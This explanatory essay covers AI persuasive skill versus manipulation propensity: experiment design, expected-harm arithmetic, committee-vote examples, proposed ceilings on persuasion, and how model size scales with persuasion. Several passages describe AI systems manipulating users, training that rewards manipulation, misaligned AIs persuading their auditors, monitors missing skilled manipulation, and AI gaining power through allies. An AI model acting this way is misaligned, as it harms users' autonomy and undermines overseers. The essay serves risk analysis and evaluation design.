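# Growth in AI persuasive skill and the danger of an unchanged tendency to manipulate

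## Persuasive skill, manipulation propensity and how each is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's minds in conversation. Some researchers measure a model's persuasive skill, meaning how far it can move a person's beliefs or behaviour when it tries. Others measure its manipulation propensity, meaning how often it tries to manipulate people when it has the opportunity. A new model can be more skilled than its predecessor but no more inclined to manipulate, and it is not obvious whether such a model is more dangerous.

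Suppose an older and a newer model have the same propensity to manipulate, each attempting it in 1 of every 100 conversations, or 10,000 times in a million. If 5% of the older model's attempts succeed and 20% of the newer model's do, the older model manipulates 500 people and the newer one 2,000. A safety test that only counts attempts gives both models the same score, so if the older model passed, the newer one passes too, despite manipulating four times as many people. Whether the older model's pass is evidence about the newer one depends on what the test measured and what counts as manipulation.

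### What counts as manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out the definitions that Google DeepMind later adopted for its own tests. It defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. The definition excludes coercion, which works by threats and similar means, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

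Persuasion in this sense can be honest or dishonest, though the two often mix. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair their decision-making. For example, people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so a chatbot selling insurance might describe every refusal as a loss. Manipulation can bypass a person's reasoning by going unnoticed, or counter it by stirring up a fear or desire that conflicts with a judgement they still hold.

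Deception is the form of manipulation that creates a false belief. A chatbot that invents a deadline deceives the user, while one that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off may manipulate without saying anything false.

Many philosophers add that manipulation must be intentional and covert. El-Sayed and colleagues require neither in their definition of a manipulative output, which depends only on how the output is likely to work on people. The definition can therefore be applied to a language model without settling whether the model has intentions. It also allows an attempt to count as manipulation even if it fails. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind paper that applies these definitions, refers to "deliberately" circumventing a person's reasoning, but it measures the text of replies and what people do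 afterwards, without testing for intent.

The use of "persuasion" varies outside this literature. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something different. The broader sense, which includes manipulation, fits the experiments better, because most of them record whether people changed their minds without distinguishing honest arguments from dishonest ones. Telling them apart would be difficult anyway. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Chatbots can mix methods too, and a reply with nine true statistics and one false one is hard to classify as honest or dishonest.

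These definitions separate two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the manipulation itself, which fails to respect a person's ability to reason and decide. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against the act, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. Outcome harm lies in what the person then believes or does. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change is bad for someone. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For example, a chatbot might give someone excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

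Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. A regulator who cares mainly about outcomes has a strong reason to ask about skill, since a failed attempt changes nobody's mind, while one who cares about process has reason to count manipulation attempts whether or not they work.

### How a persuasion experiment works

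Researchers usually measure persuasive skill with randomised experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Participants first rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100. Most then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a language model instructed to persuade them, while a randomly chosen control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again.

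With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, in their politics, their stubbornness and everything else, so a later difference between them must come from the conversation or from chance. The control group also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because answering questions about an issue makes people think about it. It accounts less well for politeness, since someone who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot arguing for a policy may raise their rating a little because that seems to be expected.

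The persuasive effect is a simple subtraction:

*persuasive effect = average agreement afterwards among people the system tried to persuade − average agreement afterwards in the control group*

Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people and assigns half to a chatbot that argues for a new railway line and half to a control group with no chatbot. Both groups start with an average agreement of 45. Afterwards the chatbot group averages 57 and the control group 47. The persuasive effect is the difference between these two averages, 57 − 47, or 10 percentage points. The chatbot group's 12-point rise overstates the effect because the control group rose by 2 points without a chatbot.

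Chance still leaves some uncertainty. If the ratings in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 28 points, the standard error of the difference is √(28²/1,000 + 28²/1,000), or about 1.25 points. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate then runs from about 7.5 to 12.5 points. Ratings from before the conversation help to narrow this interval, because they explain much of why people differ afterwards, but they are not essential. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) asked almost 26,000 US adults for their opinion only once, after some of them had read a persuasive message, and relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

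The measured persuasive effect of an AI depends on what the control group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, which rules out the possibility that merely chatting with an AI shifts opinions. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group a set of cards that argued for one side, so their comparison measures how much more effect a conversation has than one-sided reading. The same chatbot would appear less persuasive in their experiment than in one where the control group saw no arguments, so results from these studies are not directly comparable.

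The measured effect also depends on how much people agree at the start. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points, however good the argument. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate initial support for the part of their 2025 study that used ten fixed issues.

### What a 10-point effect means

A 10-point effect is a shift in the average, which is different from 10% of people changing sides. Each row of the table below shows a different way for the average of a group of ten people to rise from 45 to 55. "Changing sides" means crossing the midpoint of 50. The numbers are again invented, and for simplicity the control group does not change.

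| Ratings before | What happens | Share who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Five people at 20, five at 70 | Everyone moves up 10 points | 0% |
| Five people at 20, five at 70 | Two people jump from 20 to 70, and nobody else moves | 20% |
| Ten people at 45 | Everyone moves up 10 points | 100% |

Simon compares a shift of this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. That picture fits the first row but not the second, where most people are unmoved and a few are converted. Researchers have to count conversions separately. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study reports the share of initial opponents who ended up in support, alongside the average shift. Akbulut and colleagues count "belief flips", where a person crosses 50 in the direction the model was arguing for.

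Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. If one chatbot has an effect of 8 points and another has an effect of 10, the second is 2 points, or 25%, more persuasive. Both descriptions are correct, but headlines tend to use the larger number.

People can agree with a cause and do nothing for it, so Akbulut and colleagues recorded not only attitudes but also behaviour, such as whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment. They call the change that follows an interaction its "persuasive efficacy". They chose "persuasive" over "manipulative" because they could not tell which part of a conversation had produced the change. If someone changes their mind after ten replies, two of which contained appeals to fear, the other eight may have been the cause. Efficacy is the change researchers observe in a particular experiment, whether or not manipulation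 caused it, and they hope to infer from it the underlying ability, which is skill.

### Scale, post-training and elicitation

Developers build a language model in stages, and its persuasive skill may depend on any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The computer does this by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A model's scale is its size, and there are two common ways to measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues counted parameters in their 2024 study. In 2025 they used pretraining computation, the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. For the models whose details are public, their figures match a standard rule of thumb:

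*computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text*

A model's size can be measured by its number of parameters or by the computation used to train it. The two usually rise together, but not always. Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), while Qwen1.5-32B has four times as many parameters but learned from only 4 trillion tokens. Training them took nearly the same amount of computation.

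Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining to shape how a model behaves in use. It turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. It can also target persuasion directly, for example with a reward model, a second model trained to score replies by how much they are likely to change a listener's mind. Post-training complicates claims about scale because the largest commercial models have also had the most elaborate post-training, using methods their developers keep secret. To separate the two, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models with publicly available parameters identical post-training, so that differences between them would mostly reflect scale. They also made the reverse comparison, using two versions of GPT-4o that were probably equal in scale. The versions, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and March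 2025, differed in persuasiveness.

Elicitation is how testers bring out a model's best performance, using prompts, extra training or tools. A model that scores poorly when told only to be persuasive may do much better when told to argue from facts and evidence. A skill score is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum, because someone with a better prompt may get more persuasive arguments from the model.

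### Counting attempts

Measuring propensity requires a different procedure, because it concerns what a model does when it has some freedom to choose. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false claims of urgency. A separate language model marked the cues it found in each reply. The propensity score is the proportion of replies with at least one cue, so a reply that contains both an appeal to guilt and a false promise counts once.

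The measured rate of manipulation depends on whether replies or conversations are counted. If 5% of replies contain a manipulative cue and the cues occur independently, a conversation with five replies has a 1 − 0.95⁵ chance of containing at least one, or about 23%. A developer could truthfully report either figure. The instructions given to the model also affect what is measured. In one condition, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative cues. In another, they gave it a hidden goal and warned it not to deceive, without telling it to manipulate. The explicit instruction mostly tests whether the model will comply. The hidden goal comes closer to testing its inclination to manipulate, although the situation is still constructed by researchers and is unlike an ordinary request, such as help with a recipe.

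A skill score and a propensity score measure different things, so neither can substitute for the other. A model might be highly persuasive with honest arguments and almost never manipulate, or it might appeal to guilt in every reply and persuade nobody. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Even both scores together would not provide the figures that differ in the example of the older and newer models, which are success rates for *manipulation attempts*. Most persuasion experiments measure success by any method, and a model that gets better at using facts has not necessarily become better at exploiting guilt or fear.

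The example has a close counterpart in European regulation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can comply with the parts of the AI Act that deal with the most capable models. The Code is voluntary (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). It lists the capability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" separately from the tendency to do so. It also allows a developer to skip independent outside evaluation of a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable.

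To qualify, the new model needs more than an equal propensity to manipulate. It must score no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and there must be no known difference in capabilities or propensities that would foreseeably raise it. The newer model in the example fails these conditions, but its developer might never find out. The Code asks only for "light-weight" benchmarks at this step, and a manipulation attempt succeeds only if a real person changes their mind. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are insufficient for measuring manipulation, and Hackenburg and colleagues had already made the same point about persuasiveness in 2024. A developer who ran only quick automated tests could see two identical scores and conclude in good faith that the newer model was as safe as the older one.

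## Theoretical arguments about a constant tendency and growing skill

The case for worrying about an AI system that is more skilled but no more inclined to manipulate takes only a few steps. Compare a newer system with an older one, and suppose that:

1. The newer system tries to manipulate people as often as the older one, given the same opportunities.
2. Its attempts succeed more often.
3. People give it at least as many opportunities.
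4. Each success does at least as much harm on average, and failed attempts do none.

The newer system therefore does more outcome harm through manipulation. Its process harm per opportunity stays the same, because it attempts manipulation at the same rate.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Most disagreement is about whether the tendency to manipulate stays constant as skill grows and how successful attempts at manipulation can become.

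### A simple model of expected harm

The argument can be written as a multiplication:

*expected harm = opportunities × propensity × chance of success × harm per success*

In an example with invented numbers, an older and a newer AI system each attempt manipulation in only 0.1% of a million conversations, or 1,000 times. If the older system succeeds in 2% of its attempts and the newer one in 20%, the older system manipulates 20 people and the newer one 200. If harm is proportional to the number of successes, the newer system does ten times as much harm.

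In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) use a similar equation to study how AI systems might talk people into weakening human control over AI. They multiply how often a risky decision comes up, the probability that it goes wrong, and the damage if it does. For persuasion to cause the wrong decision, a person has to discuss the matter with an AI, the AI has to attempt persuasion, and the attempt has to work. A more persuasive model's attempts are more likely to work, which raises the total risk.

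The model assumes that one factor can change while the others stay constant, but a new system usually changes several at once, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge. Opportunities alone can grow quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, weekly users of ChatGPT rose from 200 million to 700 million in about a year. If propensity, skill and the number of opportunities per user stayed the same, that growth would multiply expected harm by 3.5.

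The model also leaves out the effects of failure. Levy and colleagues point out that a specious argument can make a person trust the AI less, and so make the harmful decision less likely. Including this strengthens the effect of growing skill, because a more skilled system fails less often and so puts fewer people on guard. Suppose each success does 100 units of harm and each failure prevents 1 unit. The older system's 1,000 attempts then do 20 × 100 − 980 × 1 = 1,020 units of harm, and the newer system's do 200 × 100 − 800 × 1 = 19,200, about 19 times as much.

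### When harm depends on persuading several people

Harm is not always proportional to the number of people manipulated. A committee of five might approve a dangerous project only if at least three members vote for it. Suppose an AI system tries to manipulate all five, and succeeds or fails with each of them independently. If its chance of success with any one member is *p*, its chance of winning a majority is:

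*10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵*

The three terms are the chances of persuading exactly three, exactly four and all five members, and their total is the chance of the harmful decision. When skill with individuals rises tenfold, taking *p* from 5% to 50%, that total rises more than 400-fold, from about 0.12% to 50%.

A majority vote among independent people is one arrangement of many, and the effect of the same tenfold improvement depends heavily on which arrangement applies:

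| What the harmful decision requires | Chance when *p* is 5% | Chance when *p* is 50% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five people | 22.6% | 96.9% | about 4 times |
| Five people who always decide alike | 5% | 50% | 10 times |
| At least three of five independent people | 0.12% | 50% | about 430 times |
| All five independent people | 0.00003% | 3.1% | 100,000 times |

Requiring everyone's agreement gives the largest multiplier but the lowest final risk, so the multiplier alone is a poor measure of danger. It does show how badly experience with a weak manipulator can mislead. An organisation that needs a majority for every important decision might see hundreds of manipulation attempts fail, conclude that its safeguards work, and then encounter a system that succeeds half the time.

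This result depends heavily on committee members deciding independently. Members talk to each other, read the same documents and may all consult the same chatbot. If they always decide alike, the majority rule gives no protection, and the risk from the older system is 5% instead of 0.12%. The growth in risk is then smaller, but only because the risk started higher. However, members who compare notes may notice that the chatbot has told each of them something different, a possibility the formula leaves out.

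### What it means for a tendency to stay fixed

"The same tendency to manipulate" can mean at least three things: a fixed rate of manipulative replies, a fixed rate of attempts per opportunity, or a fixed rule about when to manipulate. These have different consequences as skill grows.

A count of manipulative cues most directly measures the rate of manipulative replies. Even if that rate stays fixed, more people are exposed to manipulation if they find the newer model better company and talk to it for longer. At 0.1% of replies, about 0.5% of five-reply conversations contain a cue, but about 2% of 20-reply conversations do. The count also depends on noticing the cues, and Levy and colleagues warn that a monitor may miss some persuasion by highly skilled models. If so, a steady or falling count could mean that the manipulation has become harder to recognise.

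The simple model assumes a fixed rate of attempts to manipulate per opportunity. Under this assumption, the rate stays the same from one AI model to the next, so a developer who measures 0.1% on the older model can expect 0.1% on the newer one.

The same rule for when to manipulate produces different rates of manipulation in the older and newer models. Suppose both attempt manipulation when the chance of success is at least 10%. The newer model is more persuasive, so more situations meet that threshold. The table divides a million conversations by how trusting the person is.

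| Person | Conversations | Older model's chance of success | Newer model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very trusting | 1,000 | 20% | 80% |
| Fairly trusting | 99,000 | 2% | 20% |
| Wary | 900,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The older model attempts manipulation only with the 1,000 very trusting people, a rate of 0.1%, and succeeds 200 times. The newer model also attempts it with the fairly trusting people, which brings it to 100,000 attempts, a rate of 10%, and 20,600 successes. A developer who assumed the rate would stay at 0.1% would have expected only 1,000 attempts from the newer model. The 0.1% rate was accurate for the older model, but it mostly reflected that model's lack of skill.

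Training could lead a system to follow such a rule without calculating anything or wanting to deceive anyone. If a model gains 9 points when manipulation succeeds and loses 1 point when it fails, the average reward for an attempt is positive exactly when the chance of success exceeds 10%. No developer would choose that scoring system on purpose, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training on human feedback may already reward models for manipulating users. Where it does, a more skilled model earns the reward more often, and further training strengthens the habit. Greater skill would then increase the tendency to manipulate, which is more dangerous than the constant tendency the argument assumes.

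Counting manipulation attempts in a single test cannot show whether a model has a fixed rate of manipulation or a fixed rule for when to manipulate, since either could produce a rate of 0.1%. In discussing deception, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that definitions that ignore the system's mind may give up useful tools for analysis. But testers could study a rule from behaviour alone, by giving the same model two sets of simulated users, one gullible and one suspicious. If the model manipulates the gullible users far more often, its behaviour depends on its chance of success, and its average rate of manipulation should rise as that chance improves.

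It is hard to confirm that a model's rate of manipulation has stayed constant when that rate is very low, as Levy and colleagues expect it to be by default in leading models. At a true rate of 0.1%, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of finding no manipulation. Testers would need roughly 23,500 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, by the usual statistical standard. If a developer reports that a new model is no more manipulative than the last, the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

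### Who has made the argument

Early versions of the argument appeared on internet forums about AI risk. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discussed software that people would use on each other. The post opens with the forum writer Wei Dai's prediction of a system that finds the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any target audience. In this version the AI needs no tendency to manipulate, because its users supply one. People have always wanted to win others over, and better tools could do damage even if that desire never grew. Kokotajlo expected some deterioration in society's ability to work out what is true, but probably not a massive one, since progress would be gradual and defences would improve too.

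By 2021, writers on the same forums had also argued that developers may produce persuasive systems without meaning to if they train on whether people find an argument convincing. This is easier to measure than whether the argument is correct, which takes experts to check.

In the best-known forecast, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2023 that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Three years later, Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive AI would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including himself, meaning roughly that one encounter would be enough to persuade them. Tadepalli, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), quotes both as evidence that the worry reaches the top of the industry, but argues that AI's persuasiveness in experiments has not carried over to the real world.

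Between those two forecasts, some commentators began to claim that AI was already more persuasive than humans. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced in *Import AI 414* (Clark, May 2025) that "superpersuasion is here", after a study found Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than humans at leading people towards both correct and false answers. In *Import AI 462* (Clark, June 2026), he wrote that AI could "decisively out-persuade humans", citing experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The researchers warned that AI systems with misaligned objectives (goals their developers did not intend) could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

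Nearly all of these statements are about skill. Altman, Musk and Clark said that AI was or would become extremely persuasive, which is one premise of the argument, but their quoted remarks don't address how often a system would try to manipulate anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers tendency, but does not treat it as constant. It suggests that systems may become more persuasive as their capabilities improve, users grow more dependent on them and developers train them on user feedback, and that training on user feedback may also make them more manipulative. It says the risk could increase sharply or could plateau because of real-world complications. Levy and colleagues come closest to the full argument, because they separate the probability that a system attempts manipulation from the probability that the attempt works, and trace what happens when the probability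 of success rises.

How far AI's persuasive skill has already grown depends partly on what counts as skill. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include capturing attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies, as well as winning an argument. By that standard, Linch puts current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. The next level is the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy. The highest is "genuinely superhuman persuasion", which would be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. A system can therefore beat experts in a timed text conversation, as Clark emphasises, and still be far from superhuman in Linch's sense.

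### Arguments for a ceiling on persuasion

If persuasion has a natural limit not far above what skilled people already achieve, growing skill will soon stop mattering. Several obstacles might create such a limit, and they act on different parts of the model.

The obstacle sceptics raise most often is getting people's attention. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an existing view is harder still. Tadepalli similarly points out that participants in experiments have volunteered for a long conversation, while a real canvasser has to talk fast before the door closes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

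In the model, scarce attention mostly reduces the number of opportunities. If only 10,000 of the million conversations take place, the older system manipulates 0.2 people on average and the newer one 2. Both figures are a hundredth of what they were, but the newer system is still ten times as harmful as the older one. Scarce attention also constrains a political campaign much more than a chatbot whose users come to it every day for help. The evidence on reach outside the laboratory, which a later section covers, is mostly about campaigns and propaganda.

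Existing attitudes limit the chance of success. Some people will not change their minds whatever they are told, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that being wrong, or changing one's beliefs, has worse consequences in real life than in an experiment. Suppose that no persuader, however skilled, can exceed a 40% chance of success with a given committee member. That ceiling rules out the 50% in the earlier example, but the chance of winning over at least three of five independent members is still about 32%, compared with 0.12% for the system that succeeds 5% of the time. A ceiling on skill is therefore little reassurance unless today's systems are already close to it.

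Distrust may limit AI persuasion, because people can protect themselves from a stranger's clever arguments by refusing to listen, without having to find the flaw. A reader's comment on the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives an evolutionary reason to expect limits. Persuading other people has affected human reproductive success for a very long time, so evolution has probably selected for it much more strongly than for mathematical ability. On this view, AI should overtake people at mathematics long before persuasion.

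The mathematical half of that prediction has held up well, but the persuasive half is less certain because evolution also worked under constraints that do not apply to software. A person has one face, voice and temperament and can practise on a few thousand people in a lifetime, whereas an AI system can learn from millions of conversations and adopt a different manner in each. Different people are persuaded by different styles, so a system that matched the right human style to each listener would outperform any individual human, even if it never found a new technique.

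Rival persuaders and defensive AI differ from the other limits because they can grow along with the threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that exposure to competing viewpoints could limit the influence of any one source. If two equally skilled systems argue opposite sides of a referendum, their effects may largely cancel out. But this requires both sides to have equally good systems, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. It also requires an opposing side, which is missing when a companion app makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off.

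A defensive system could act as the missing opponent by checking claims or flagging manipulation as it happens. It could also rewrite messages in neutral language, a technique that Levy and colleagues discuss. Rewriting would remove much of the force of flattery or false urgency, but it would do less about an invented fact, which would remain in the neutral version. It would do nothing about a defensive system that shares the manipulative tendencies of the system it guards against.

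*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also reports a more general objection from a friend of its author, who argues that people notice new tricks, push back and adapt, so easy opportunities to gain power do not last, much as in an efficient market. The post answers that Lenin, Napoleon and Hitler each gained enormous power with merely human abilities, so a ceiling at the human level would be no comfort. An AI could do the same through human allies, supporting many ambitious people at once and then concentrating on those who made progress, which would reduce its dependence on luck. The historical examples show that such a rise is possible, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is, because the many equally determined people who failed are less well remembered. Supporting many people also helps only if their chances of success are reasonably independent and nobody notices that they share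 a sponsor.

### Binder's argument from honest self-interest

Most of these obstacles rest on the assumption that persuasion means overcoming resistance. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues instead that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it is in their interests, and that the easiest way to do that is to find something that really is. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the other person and itself (or whoever deployed it), and could then present the evidence. Manipulation might add to its influence, but Binder thinks that a sufficiently intelligent system would be well above human ability even if it used only honest persuasion.

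The title draws a comparison with financial market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares and profit from the difference in price. They produce nothing tangible, but buyers and sellers are willing to pay to trade when they want. A persuader at the centre of a network can do something similar with favours. Two people may have nothing to offer each other, but each may have something that a third person wants.

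Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, as described in Robert Caro's biography *Master of the Senate*. When Johnson became Democratic leader in the US Senate, the position carried almost no formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Committee places went largely by seniority, so many senators sat on committees they did not particularly want. Johnson treated all 203 places as tradable and persuaded senators to exchange them. The senators got committees they valued more, and Johnson gained influence because everyone knew he had arranged the trades and might not do so again.

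Among 203 places there are 20,503 possible two-way swaps and more than 2.7 million ways to rotate three places among their holders. Many of these trades would be pointless or would involve two places held by the same senator. A person could never examine them all, but a computer could do so in moments if it knew what each senator wanted. Learning what people want is the difficult part, though Binder expects it to get easier over time. Once an AI becomes known for solving problems, people bring it more of them and reveal more about themselves.

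This kind of persuasion avoids several of the proposed ceilings. Attention is less scarce when people come looking for the persuader. Prior attitudes are less of an obstacle because a good offer appeals to what someone already wants, without changing any deep belief. Distrust matters less when people can check the benefits for themselves. Johnson gained great power even though many senators disliked and distrusted him. A defensive AI that looked after its user's interests would often advise accepting the deal.

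Another forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, reaches a similar conclusion about trust. It argues that people are wrong to imagine a salesman, because believing a highly capable AI will usually be in their interest. The question is whether they will notice when something is off. The post describes manipulation by a mostly reliable adviser that sometimes misleads people who have come to trust it, whereas in Binder's argument every statement could be true.

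Binder argues that honest deals are dangerous because of their combined effect. Each person gains from their own deal but would prefer that the AI did not become so powerful, and refusing does almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting. Suppose each of a million people can gain £100 from a deal with the AI, and each deal increases its power in a way that costs all of them £0.0002 each. It clearly makes sense for each person to accept, but if they all do, each gains £100 and loses £200. No one has been deceived, and a test for manipulation would correctly measure a propensity of zero.

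Competition from rival persuaders is the most defensible limit on AI persuasion. Binder accepts that competing AIs might make better offers and keep less of the gains for themselves, and that a "guardian-angel" AI might compare the offers on a person's behalf. But the competition might not stay even, because a smarter system could find better trades, then use the proceeds to gain more information and influence, which would help it find still better ones.

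The lower bound also depends on a mutually beneficial deal existing, and for many of the most worrying requests there may be none. There is no honest case for handing one's savings to a fraudster, because the fraudster's gain is the victim's loss. Side payments can sometimes create a deal where none existed, as when Johnson traded a vote for help with a local project, but an offer large enough to buy an auditor's approval of an unsafe system is a bribe. The auditor might well accept it, but legal authorities and the auditor's employer can respond to bribery without having to win an argument. Binder's argument therefore supports a high lower bound on the total influence a capable AI could gain, but a much weaker one on its ability to get a particular person to do a particular thing.

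True benefits do not always persuade people either. Health authorities have spent decades presenting good evidence that people should exercise more, with modest results. One reply is that inactive people really do prefer comfort now to health in 30 years, so the campaigns offer them a trade they do not want. That may be right, but if "interest" means whatever people turn out to choose, the claim that appeals to interest are persuasive becomes true by definition. The claim is more useful as a prediction that a system that knows what someone responds to will make more persuasive offers than one that knows only what would be good for them. Manipulating someone also requires knowing what they respond to.

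### Could greater skill reduce manipulation?

If honest persuasion becomes powerful enough, a system might have less reason to manipulate. A person who has a strong case and can explain it rarely needs to lie, and lying puts future trust at risk. The rule "manipulate when it would work" would then misdescribe the system's behavior as its skill grows, and "manipulate when honesty would not be enough" might be more accurate.

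Whether this happens depends on how quickly the two kinds of skill improve and on whether the facts support what the system is trying to achieve. Suppose a system uses whichever method is more likely to succeed, after subtracting 5 percentage points from manipulation's chance of success to account for the risk of being caught. It has 1,000 opportunities to persuade someone to take an action, which would be good for the person in 900 cases and harmful in the other 100.

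| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success rate when the action is good for the person | 10% | 60% |
| Honest success rate when the action is harmful | 2% | 2% |
| Manipulative success rate in either case | 20% | 63% |

The older system manipulates every time, because manipulation scores 15% after the 5-point penalty, while honesty scores 10% in the good cases and 2% in the harmful ones. The newer system argues honestly in the 900 good cases, where honesty scores 60% and manipulation 58%. It still manipulates in the 100 harmful cases, because honesty works only 2% of the time there. The manipulation rate has fallen from 100% to 10%, and most people who deal with the newer system receive honest advice, so process harm does fall.

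The number of people harmed, however, has more than tripled. The older system manipulated 20 people into doing something bad for them, and the newer one manipulates 63. Because it is more skilled, the newer system no longer manipulates in the cases where manipulation did the least damage, but its manipulation is more effective in the rest. A developer who tracked only the overall rate of manipulation would record a 90% improvement and miss the increase in harm.

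## Model size and persuasion in written messages and AI-to-AI tests

The worry that an unchanged tendency to manipulate will become more dangerous depends on persuasive skill continuing to grow. Developers have made models larger for years, mostly to improve other abilities. If size alone made models more persuasive, they might also become better at manipulating people without anyone intending it.

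In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with short messages from 24 language models. The paper is the published version of the 2024 study described earlier.

### How the researchers isolated size

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words in favour of each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college or tightening border restrictions. The models wrote 720 messages in total. The prompts were plain requests for a persuasive argument and included no information about the reader.

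The researchers recruited 25,982 people in April and May 2024 and randomly assigned each to one issue. About 75% read a message from one of the models, 5% read a human-written message that had persuaded people in earlier research, and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue, which gave an agreement score from 0 to 100.

To separate the effects of size and post-training, the researchers took 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, that had only been pretrained. They then trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples from a public dataset of general instructions and good responses. The models came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon), each released in several sizes. Models in the same family mostly share a similar design and training text, so comparing them comes close to varying size alone.

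A pilot study with 2,325 people tested whether the choice of post-training dataset affects a model's persuasiveness. The researchers post-trained Llama-2-7B on three different public datasets and compared the results with Meta's own version of the model. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the four versions. Ordinary post-training therefore seems to have little effect on how persuasive short messages are, although nobody had trained any of these versions specifically to persuade.

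The other two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the most capable available at the time. Their developers had done the post-training and kept the models' sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each as a cautious lower bound.

### The logarithmic curve

Messages from a model of average size had a persuasive effect of 5.77 points. Larger models tended to do better, and the researchers described the relationship with a logarithmic curve:

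*effect = a + b × log₁₀(size)*

Here *a* sets the height of the curve and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in parameters. The paper estimates a gain of 1.26 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count. A tenfold increase is about 2.3 units, so *b* is about 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.3.

| Increase in parameters | Gain in persuasive effect | Gain per billion parameters added |
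|---|---|---|
| 70 million to 700 million | 2.9 points | 4.6 points |
| 700 million to 7 billion | 2.9 points | 0.46 points |
| 7 billion to 70 billion | 2.9 points | 0.046 points |
| 70 billion to 700 billion | 2.9 points | 0.0046 points |

Each row adds the same number of points but needs ten times as many new parameters as the row before. Each added parameter therefore raises the score by less, though on this curve the gain never reaches zero. Doubling a model's size always adds about 0.9 points, and adding 10 points would take a model about 2,800 times larger. The rise would eventually stop at the top of the rating scale.

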